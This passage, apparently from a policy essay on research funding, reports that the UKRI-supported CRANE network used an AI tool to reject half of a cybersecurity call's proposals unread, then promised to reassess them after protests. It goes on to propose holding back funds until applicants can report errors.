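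The first stage went wrong in a recent British cybersecurity call. CRANE, a research network that UKRI supports, used an AI tool to reject half of the proposals before any person had read them, according to Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026). Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026) reports that CRANE promised to reassess all the applications after academics protested. A retrospective test, like the one UKRI plans, would have been a safer way to try the tool.

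A fund can repair such a mistake only if it has kept the applications and still has money to award. The illustrative fund could hold back £450,000, enough for one average grant, until applicants have had a few weeks to report errors. If nobody finds one, the money can go to the next project in the random order.
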